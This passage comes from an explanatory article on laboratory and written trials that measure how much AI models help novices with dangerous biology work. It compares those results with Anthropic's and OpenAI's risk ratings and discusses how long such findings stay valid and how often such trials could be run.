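Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Opus 4 than the laboratory trial alone would have required. In Anthropic's own written trial, the model's uplift was 2.53 times, close to the 2.8 that the company considered the limit of acceptable risk. The laboratory trial's best estimates were about half that, and the upper ends of its intervals, at 2.62, were just below 2.8. Anthropic based that limit on its analysis of the real-world threat, so a physical trial is at least as suitable as a written one for testing whether a model exceeds it. But participants in the laboratory trial could use models from three companies, so it gives no separate result for Opus 4.

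OpenAI's High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 also look cautious. The trial, which was running at the time, found no clear improvement in novices' ability to complete work far less dangerous than making a weapon. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and OpenAI has never said how large an improvement would justify a High rating.

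The written study's results suggest that several ratings were not cautious enough. Only 11% of its participants used Claude Opus 4, so most of the measured uplift came from models that their developers had placed below the relevant thresholds, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Novices using these models scored 41% on questions about handling dangerous pathogens, while experts scored 31%. A developer that relied on written tests to rule out meaningful help for novices could not have cleared these models. The physical trial, which included o3 and the Gemini 2.5 models, gives those models' ratings some support, but the companies didn't have its results when they assigned the ratings.

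The trials also bear on OpenAI's argument that o1-preview could not replace the hands-on skills that novices lack. If stronger models made no clear difference to novices a year later, OpenAI was probably right that o1-preview did not enable them. But its reason was at best incomplete, because bad advice also held people back. This matters for later models because any protection from a model's mistakes ends once a developer fixes them, whereas a lack of practical skill would protect the public for as long as novices remain inexperienced. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never a strong defence.

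RAND's 2024 study of attack plans had also found no benefit from older models. Neither result is much evidence about how AI affects experts. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a physical laboratory, which is closer to what Anthropic needed to know about Mythos 5. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research.

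### What the trials can say about newer models

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were well behind the best available. Four leading models had come out during the eight-week trial alone. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Rodriguez and colleagues provide the nearest substitute for another trial. In November 2026 they reported that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but their evidence is also limited to written advice, and only another trial can show how many more people would succeed in the lab with better advice.

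Research on other claims about language models also suggests that the 2025 results may be out of date. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings with newer models and classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings concerned mistakes that newer models no longer make. These experiments tested models, not people in laboratories, so the 2025 results that depend on human skill may last longer. In September 2026, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, according to which AI still helps even professional scientists less with experiments than with other research.

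A larger effect in the next trial would change risk estimates, though perhaps less than one would expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Although the 2025 trial settled little about the models' effect, the forecasters' estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw its results and one another's forecasts.

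Righetti wants large trials about twice a year to check whether labs can trust the quicker tests they run before each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for building leading biology benchmarks, and he thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the trial, far too long for a release schedule. His plan therefore relies on labs tightening a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds more danger than expected, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.
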